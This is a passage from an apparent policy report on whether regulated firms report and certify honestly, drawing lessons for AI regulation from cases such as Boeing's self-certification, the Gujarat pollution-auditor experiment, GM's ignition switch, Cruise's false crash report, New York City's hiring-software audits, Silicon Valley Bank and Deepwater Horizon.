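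The FAA tested Boeing before letting it resume certifying 737 and 787 jets as fit to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), the FAA said that its findings on production quality were comparable whichever of them did the work. The agency will continue to inspect and audit Boeing's production.

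### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

We cannot tell from the MAX case how much self-certification was to blame. Even if government engineers had done the work of Boeing's representatives, an agency whose managers sided with Boeing might have approved the same aircraft. A fair test would compare many similar firms, some of which choose and pay their own inspectors and some of which do not.

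Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan set up such a test with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit an annual report by an outside auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it could close polluting plants or have their electricity cut off. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

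The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
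- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants still under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. They could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

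Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If plants had really been aiming to land just under the limit, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

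Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit for particles, when only 14% belonged there.

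Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

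The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to rule out chance. A plant could cut its pollution considerably and still exceed the limits. For one common measure of water pollution, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the engineers' readings averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would take an average plant from 191 to about 148, still nearly five times the limit. The regulator also kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

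The researchers introduced random assignment, the common pool and the repeat readings together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment as a whole is still strong evidence that the way a firm's inspectors are chosen, paid and checked can change both what they report and what the firm does.

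### Garages that compete for customers

New York's vehicle inspections involve a similar conflict of interest in a market with thousands of inspectors. The state licenses private garages to test the emissions of passenger cars and fixes the price of a test. A garage therefore cannot attract customers with a discount, but it can offer them a pass, which they value more. Many garages also repair cars, and a loyal customer may be worth thousands of dollars a year.

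Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival nearby meant a pass for roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

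The study was observational, and garages might cluster in areas where people keep their cars in better condition. But the effect remained when the researchers compared cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university. These garages have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. It had more effect on older cars, whose results are easier to manipulate because the rules let them pass with more of their self-checks incomplete.

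New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. Honest garages then risk losing business to them. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. These penalties affected about 1.5% of the garages in the study, so the risk of punishment may be too small to outweigh the value of a loyal customer.

Evidence from Chile suggests that removing competition between vehicle inspectors reduces misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, finds that misreporting begins as soon as a second inspection company enters a local market. Giving each market to a single company lowered the pass rate and permanently reduced emissions without making the service worse. When only one company serves a market, drivers cannot punish it for honest inspections by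 going elsewhere. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to serve the market.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks are a closer parallel to Boeing, because they use their own staff and models to satisfy a safety rule. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay, and to hold more of it for riskier loans. Under an international reform that Germany adopted in the 2000s, a bank could measure the risk of its loans with standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate its own weights with its own model.

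Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion and must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans after weighting them for risk. With a risk weight of 100%, it needs €80 million of capital. If its model lowers the weight to 60%, it needs only €48 million and can use the other €32 million elsewhere. The bank gains whether the loans are safer or the model underestimates their risk.

German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model, so researchers could compare loans under the two systems. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the banks' models underestimated the share of borrowers who would default by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default, the true figure would be between 2.5% and 3%. An earlier version of the paper reports that loans made under the new system had higher default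 and loss rates than other loans, yet lower risk weights.

The banks seem to have underreported risk deliberately. Errors in their models would not prove this on their own, because defaults are hard to forecast. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew those loans were riskier. The published version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), adds that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. The reform also favoured large banks at the expense of small ones.

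Supervisors had examined and approved these models before the banks could use them, so approving a method in advance may not be enough to control self-certification. A model can look reasonable on paper and still contain many small choices that all favour the bank.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that the people who know most about a complicated product work for the company that makes it. A regulator would struggle to hire enough specialists to match them, and would be slow if it checked everything itself. AI developers, who run many of the safety tests on their own models, can make the same argument. Delegation also frees government inspectors for other work. Funk reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, said inspectors would now be able to concentrate on finding defects earlier in the manufacturing process.

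The defenders can also point to the record of US airlines, which had no major fatal crash from February 2009 to January 2025 while flying aircraft whose makers had certified much of their own work. Leniency on the scale found in Gujarat would surely have caused more deaths.

This record is impressive, but aviation has other protections that the plants and garages lacked. Crashes are impossible to hide, and independent investigators look for their causes. The victims are the airline's customers, and a manufacturer with a reputation for unsafe aircraft loses orders. A driver whose dirty car passes inspection suffers almost nothing, since the smoke harms other people. Aviation's safety is therefore weak evidence that delegation would work in an industry where the harm is hard to see or falls mainly on outsiders.

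The argument from expertise holds up better against the studies. Auditors in Gujarat had to take standard measurements, which many qualified people could do, whereas the FAA could not pick an engineer at random from another company and expect them to understand the 737 MAX. But Boeing's authorised representatives had the knowledge that delegation relies on, and it did not reach the regulator. They asked about the single sensor three years before the first crash, and raised the problem of false readings again in 2016. Lack of expertise does not fully explain the poor reports in Gujarat either, since some of the same audit firms produced better ones when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

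A regulator can therefore keep a firm's experts and change their incentives, for example by having a say in their appointment and pay. It can also repeat some of their work. The FAA's alternating weeks resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results before deciding whether to return its powers. The trial is good evidence that Boeing's staff can apply the FAA's standard, but much weaker evidence of what they will do once the comparison stops. Unannounced repeat checks on a random sample of finished aircraft would provide that evidence and cost far less than checking every aircraft.

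Repeat checks are harder to apply to design approval, which depends on thousands of judgements rather than a single reading that can be taken again. For designs, the regulator needs to see the unfavourable results the firm already has. A rule requiring Boeing to hand over the 2012 simulator result would have given the FAA a reason to question MCAS four years before it approved the aircraft. The House committee thought there was a strong case for such a rule.

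## Do firms report what the law tells them to report?

Boeing told Congress that no rule obliged it to share its worrying simulator result. Other firms have kept quiet despite a clear duty to report. The first frontier AI laws, in California and New York, are mostly disclosure rules, so their value depends largely on whether firms report what the rules require.

### Clinical trial results

If a company runs six trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of certain trials, meaning the organisations in charge of them, to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. They have one year from the day the last patient is measured for the trial's main outcome.

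For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in 2017 resolved this with criteria that anyone can check against the register, and results from the first trials under it were due in January 2018. The regulation also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results.

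DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and late for another 22.9%. The remaining 36.2%, or 1,523 trials, had no posted results. Many of the late results missed the deadline by only a few weeks.

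After adjusting for differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report on time than those with few. The US government was the least punctual group, reporting only 31.4% of its own trials on time.

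This counts against the idea that the profit motive explains most non-compliance. A large drug company deals with the FDA constantly and employs people to meet its deadlines, while a university researcher may run one trial and forget about the register. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some companies may have been withholding results rather than running late.

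The threat of a fine can't explain why most sponsors reported. By the time of the study, the maximum fine had risen to $12,103 a day, so a trial one year overdue could have cost its sponsor $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement. The FDA had told them in 2018 that it wanted voluntary compliance. A sponsor that cared only about money and expected this to continue would have expected almost no penalty and ignored the law, yet sponsors eventually reported results for almost two-thirds of trials. Reputation, professional ethics and the wish to stay on good terms with the regulator probably explain much of that.

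The FDA has since done more, but cautiously. When a campaign group petitioned it to get tougher, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings to sponsors but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered had no reported results. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

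The share of missing results fell from 36.2% to 29.6%, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial. The older trials have also had several more years to report, so the share could have fallen even if sponsors had not become more punctual.

### Studies that drug makers owe after approval

The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further once it is on sale. Steven Woloshin and colleagues, in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), tracked the studies that companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, about a fifth had not started and just over half were complete.

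The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 although some of the agency's own experts objected, partly because there was little safety data. The manufacturer had to run a safety study with 300 patients to investigate liver damage and other side effects. By the autumn of 2025 it had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw its approval.

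Hilzenrath found that many other studies of this kind were behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news report by a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives a more favourable count. It describes an article in the journal *JAMA Network Open* which found that companies had completed the studies they owed for nearly nine out of ten drugs and had published most of the results.

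These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a study that finishes five years late can be overdue in one count and complete in a later one. If most companies eventually finish their studies, the main harm is that patients take the drug for years before anyone has the results.

The company's incentives change when the drug is approved. Until then, each month of delay costs it a month of sales, so it has a strong reason to finish its trials. Afterwards it is already selling the drug, and another study costs money and might produce bad results. Coglianese and Lazer's calculation about plant studies applies here too. Some of the delay after approval is probably innocent, since patients with a rare disease are hard to find and have less reason to join a study of a drug their doctor can already prescribe. But the regulator has much more power to get an answer before approval than after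 it.

### The General Motors ignition switch

A missing trial result is easy to notice because the trial is on a public register, but people outside a firm can't tell that a report is missing if they don't know there is anything to report.

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags.

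Much of what we know comes from an inquiry that GM commissioned from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, and published in June 2014. The engineer in charge of the switch approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification. By 2005 GM had reports of cars stalling, but it classed the problem as an inconvenience to customers rather than a danger. It sent dealers a bulletin that suggested taking heavy items off the key ring.

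In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Colleagues who later investigated the crashes saw that the airbags failed in older cars but not newer ones, and could not work out why. A Wisconsin state trooper had already connected the switch with the airbags in a 2007 report on a fatal crash, and GM had a copy in its files. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared old and new switches and discovered the change.

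US law requires a carmaker to tell the road safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM accepted that some of its employees knew by the spring of 2012 that a faulty ignition switch could disable the airbags. GM told the regulator in February 2014, nearly two years later, and recalled about 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the switch.

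GM paid the regulator a civil penalty of $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, or about $13 a car. Under the 2015 agreement it paid another $900 million, and prosecutors dropped the criminal case three years later. They charged no individual employees. The two payments total about $360 a car, roughly a twentieth of what Volkswagen paid in penalties for each of its diesels.

Valukas found that knowledge of the problem was scattered among engineers, lawyers and investigators, and that the most senior executives learned of it only shortly before the recall. That may excuse the executives, but it also shows a weakness in the rule. If the five days begin only when a firm determines that a defect exists, the firm has a reason to delay that decision, and its investigators can keep asking for more evidence for years.

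### What Cruise told regulators about its crash

GM was also the majority owner of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company reported. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to the federal road safety regulator on a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical fault prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed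 a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe what happened both before and after the impact. Cruise omitted the dragging again in a second report ten days after the crash.

Cruise had given the regulator a copy of the full video on the day of the first report. The employees may have hoped that the video would be enough on its own, or that nobody would watch it closely. Either way, a regulator that receives hundreds of reports relies on the written account to decide which ones to investigate.

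In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if it kept to the terms for three years. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

Other consequences hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition, so we cannot attribute the closure to the false report alone. But as with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, regulators' power to keep a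 product off the road seems to have mattered more than their power to fine.

### New York City's hiring software law

The reporting rule clearly applied to Cruise's crash. New York City's law on hiring software, in force since July 2023, gives employers much more room to argue that it does not apply to them. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check each year whether it favours some groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants that they use such software. The law is a disclosure rule and does not require the software to be fair.

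For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers to check how many employers were complying. In the autumn of 2023 they searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, so we cannot conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, "substantially" means that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same program, the law would cover the one that gives the program's score 60% of the weight but not the one that gives the score 40% and an interview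 60%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software, and it does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

An employer without a published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that the rules don't cover its software. The students may also have missed an audit that it did publish. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which was surely true of some, but outsiders could not tell which.

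The audits that firms did publish were suspiciously favourable. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though not as proof. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

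An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to hide it. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. A firm that weighs only the money would rather risk the fine, particularly if it thinks the city is unlikely to check.

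The city was unlikely to check. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When they phoned the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

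The department had taken its list of 32 companies from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had looked for published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had published something, so the best way for an employer to avoid scrutiny was to publish nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the state's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner with a reputation for tough enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare by listing their hiring tools.

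### Why firms report more under some rules than others

Having a legal duty to report seems to make a large difference. In October 2020 thirty British universities had posted no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for about 90% of their trials that were more than 13 months past completion, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The researchers counted only four of these trials as subject to the US law. The law did cover the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, and 36% of those had no results. The comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because universities report less than companies even when they have to, and the British ones may have published their results elsewhere. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

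Outsiders also have to be able to check whether firms have met the duty. The trial register lists each trial, its sponsor and its completion date, and a sponsor is held to what it entered there, even if the entry is wrong, so anyone can work out who is late. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from Oxford, does this and names the sponsors, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance itself. New York City has no register of employers that use hiring software. It could create one by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year on whether it uses such software and, if it believes the law does not apply, why. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and an inspector could disprove a false statement.

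A public list doesn't seem to be enough without enforcement. The Oxford team had its tracker running in 2018, but the share of trials reported on time stayed flat from that July until the study ended in September 2019. DeVito and colleagues conclude that fines are needed. They are probably right, given how polluting plants in Gujarat responded when honest audits exposed them to a regulator that punished the worst offenders. But the FDA had fined nobody, so their data can't show how much difference fines would make. The list does make enforcement easier. The FDA could find 3,000 apparently overdue trials by searching a database, while New York City would have to investigate each employer that disclosed nothing just to learn whether the law applied.

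GM's switch would not have been on any list, because only GM could have added it. For hidden dangers like this one, the chance of a penalty depends on whether someone outside the firm finds out, and in GM's case that took a lawsuit by a dead woman's family. Regulators can raise that chance by inspecting internal test records without waiting for an accident, and by protecting employees who come forward. They can also measure the reporting deadline from when a firm first receives evidence of a danger, so that it gains nothing by delaying a conclusion.

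## How have regulated firms got rules weakened?

Tighter deadlines and tougher inspections help only if lawmakers adopt and keep them, and regulated firms have often persuaded lawmakers not to. In several well-known cases, an industry asked for a weaker rule and got it, and a disaster followed. The lobbying is to blame, as critics tend to claim, only if the stricter rule would have prevented the disaster. This is often harder to establish than they suggest.

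### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set tougher standards for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks faced stricter rules on capital and on holding assets they could sell quickly, as well as regular stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a severe downturn.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion in assets in early 2015 and was growing fast. That March its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold. He argued that SVB was a low-risk bank and that complying would divert money from lending to companies that created jobs. Many other regional banks and some regulators also wanted a higher threshold. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, who then led the Fed's work on bank regulation,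 had suggested $100 billion.

Congress went further in 2018, raising the general threshold to $250 billion and leaving the Fed to decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed adopted a "tailoring rule" that spared most banks of that size the stricter requirements and gave them longer to meet the rest. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021, so Tarullo's threshold would have applied to it.

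The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review describes how SVB then failed. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits, which were largely uninsured, into long-term bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, because newer bonds paid more. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank.

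Federal Reserve staff estimated how SVB would have fared under the old rules. One rule required a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. SVB would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract some of its bond losses from its capital, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. The Fed would have first stress-tested SVB in 2020 instead of 2024.

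These are real differences, but an extra $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the withdrawals on 9 March, and a tenth of the total that managers expected over two days. A capital ratio of 10.4% was still comfortably above the required level. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) gives further reasons for doubt. The severe scenario in the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it would not have exposed a bank vulnerable to rising ones. The liquidity rule gives government bonds its most favourable treatment even if their market value has dropped.

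The old rules might have helped indirectly. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, which would have given it a reason to improve a bad one. But Fed staff noted that SVB might have avoided the full liquidity requirement by deliberately keeping its foreign exposure below $10 billion, the level at which the requirement applied to banks of its size. Its managers did something similar with the bank's own limits. When their model showed in April 2022 that SVB was taking too much interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk.

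Supervisors also had plenty of power under the weaker rules. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed staff spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. The 2023 review blamed this partly on the policy change after 2018, which had encouraged a less assertive approach.

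The Fed's current leadership disputes that. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of a review by Starling, an outside consultancy. Bowman said the 2018 relaxation had not caused the supervisors' delays, the journalist Liezel Once reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026). Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt personally safer doing nothing. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history.

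Bowman is not a neutral judge, since she voted for the 2019 rule, as The American Prospect (2026) points out. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, and the first findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). But the 2023 review also has limits, because Fed staff wrote it quickly and were examining their own institution. In any case, Bowman's claim concerns the supervisors' delays and does not address the liquidity shortfall. The old rules would probably have made SVB sturdier and might have exposed its problems sooner, but they are much less likely to have stopped the run once it began.

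### Freezing opioid shipments

Like the regulators that dealt with Volkswagen and Cruise, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could do more than fine the companies it oversaw, which included distributors of prescription opioids. The law requires distributors to report suspicious orders, such as a small pharmacy suddenly asking for a huge number of pills. Over a decade, the DEA's cases against companies that failed to do so brought in nearly $425 million in fines, a tiny share of their revenue. A former DEA supervisor called the fines "a cost of doing business". But if a company's conduct posed an "imminent danger" to the public, the DEA could issue an immediate suspension order, which stopped the company's shipments of controlled drugs.

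The distributors' trade association spent several years pushing for a law to restrict this power, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce. The Los Angeles Times' *Amid opioid epidemic, rules for drug companies are loosened* (2016) reports that manufacturers and pharmacy chains, including some the DEA had pursued, also backed it. The fullest account of the campaign is *The drug industry's triumph over the DEA* (Higham and Bernstein, 2017), from an investigation by the Washington Post and 60 Minutes. It found that the industry's political committees had given at least $1.5 million to the 23 lawmakers who sponsored versions of the bill. A Justice Department official wrote in an internal email that the early version was written by Linden Barber, a lawyer who had helped design the DEA's crackdown on distributors and then left to represent drug companies.

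The industry argued publicly that the rules on suspicious orders were vague, that the DEA communicated badly, and that heavy-handed enforcement could leave patients without painkillers. The argument had some basis. Congress's audit office had reported on the communication problem in 2015, and the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patient group, later defended the law as a reasonable balance.

Congress passed the law in April 2016 by unanimous consent, a procedure for uncontroversial bills, and few members seem to have understood its effect. The DEA had opposed it for years but accepted a negotiated version. To freeze shipments, the agency now had to show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious harm or drug abuse. In slower proceedings, companies could also submit a plan to correct their conduct and ask the DEA to postpone or drop the case. The DEA's chief administrative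 law judge, John Mulrooney, wrote that the law made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a company for breaking federal law. The distributors' association denied that the law reduced enforcement.

The DEA's immediate suspension orders fell from 59 in the 2011 fiscal year to only five in 2015, before the law passed, Medical Xpress (2019) reports. That timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the story, in which the law kept the DEA from acting and people died as a result. The Washington Times (2019) argued that it undercut the Post's investigation. The figures come from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, whose *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) also found that the DEA had let manufacturers greatly increase production. The national quota for oxycodone, a widely abused opioid, more than quadrupled between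 2002 and 2013.

Keeping the old test would therefore not have prevented the epidemic, which had already killed about 200,000 people when the law passed. By then, illegally made fentanyl was also driving much of the rise in deaths, and the DEA could not stop traffickers by suspending a distributor's licence.

The industry may have influenced the DEA earlier and less visibly. In 2011, while the DEA was investigating the distributor Cardinal Health, the company's chief legal officer, a former acting deputy attorney general, wrote directly to the head of the agency to ask for a "non-adversarial" meeting. Higham and Bernstein counted at least 56 DEA and Justice Department officials who had gone to work for drug companies or their law firms since 2000. But a court had also criticised the DEA for cutting corners when it issued the orders, and feuding between its divisions may have slowed investigations.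 Nobody has worked out how much of the decline each of these explains. The 2016 law mattered mainly because it made it harder for the DEA to resume using the power.

### Offshore drilling

The offshore drilling industry helped to prevent strict rules from being adopted in the first place. The best account of this is *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the National Commission that President Obama set up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

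In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, proposed requiring oil companies to run a safety management programme. They would identify the hazards of each operation, plan how to control them and keep the plan up to date. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, wrote a voluntary standard instead, and the regulator agreed to rely on it. In 2009 the regulator proposed making four parts of the standard compulsory. Companies objected, including BP, which wrote in September that the voluntary programmes had been very successful and that it did not support such extensive and prescriptive rules.

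Seven months later, on 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. That October the regulator made the whole standard compulsory.

One of the four parts would have required companies to assess the risks of a change before making it. In the well's last days, BP's engineers repeatedly changed their plan for sealing it without formally assessing the risks. The crew then misread a pressure test that should have warned them that gas and oil could enter the well. The regulator's rules did not require this test or explain how to interpret it. A compulsory programme could have helped prevent both mistakes.

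But the 2009 proposal might not have taken effect by April 2010, and BP already had an elaborate safety management system on paper. Firms can comply with a planning rule just by producing documents, as Coglianese and Lazer warned, and the Minerals Management Service had too few experts to catch those that did. The agency also collected billions of dollars in payments for drilling rights and production, which gave it a reason to keep oil production going.

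The Commission's best evidence that regulation mattered was a comparison with Europe. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway made companies show the regulator that they were controlling their risks. Differences in the type of work or in how countries record deaths might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

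The Commission also criticised the American Petroleum Institute for both lobbying for the industry and writing its technical standards. The standards had drifted towards a level that almost every company could easily meet. When a regulator adopts such a standard, companies can comply by doing very little.

### Automatic train control and electronic brakes

American accident investigators began calling for automatic train control in 1969. The modern version, positive train control, slows or stops a train if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Congress required it only after a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install it on lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

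The railways asked for more time, saying that the system would cost billions of dollars, that much of the technology did not exist when Congress set the deadline, and that getting federal permits for thousands of radio masts had delayed them. In 2015 several of them warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than operate illegally. That October Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress.

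In December 2017 a passenger train in Washington State entered a 30-mile-an-hour bend at about 78 miles an hour and derailed, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that positive train control would have prevented the derailment. If the railway had installed it by the original deadline, those three people would probably have lived. But by 2015 most railways were so far behind that refusing an extension would have led to mass violations or a partial shutdown, not working systems. The railways may have moved slowly because they expected Congress to extend the deadline.

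The electronic brakes case is more famous but much weaker as evidence. Electronic brakes act on every wagon of a freight train at once, while ordinary brakes take hold one wagon after another as a change in air pressure travels down the train. In May 2015 the Department of Transportation ordered railways to fit electronic brakes to trains that had at least 70 tank cars of flammable liquid and ran faster than 30 miles an hour, with deadlines in 2021 and 2023. The railways argued that the brakes were expensive and their benefits unproven. That December Congress ordered more tests and a new comparison of costs and benefits, and the department repealed the rule in 2018. The Associated Press then found that the department had left up to $117 million of avoided damage out of its calculation. The department replied that correcting the mistake would not change the result.

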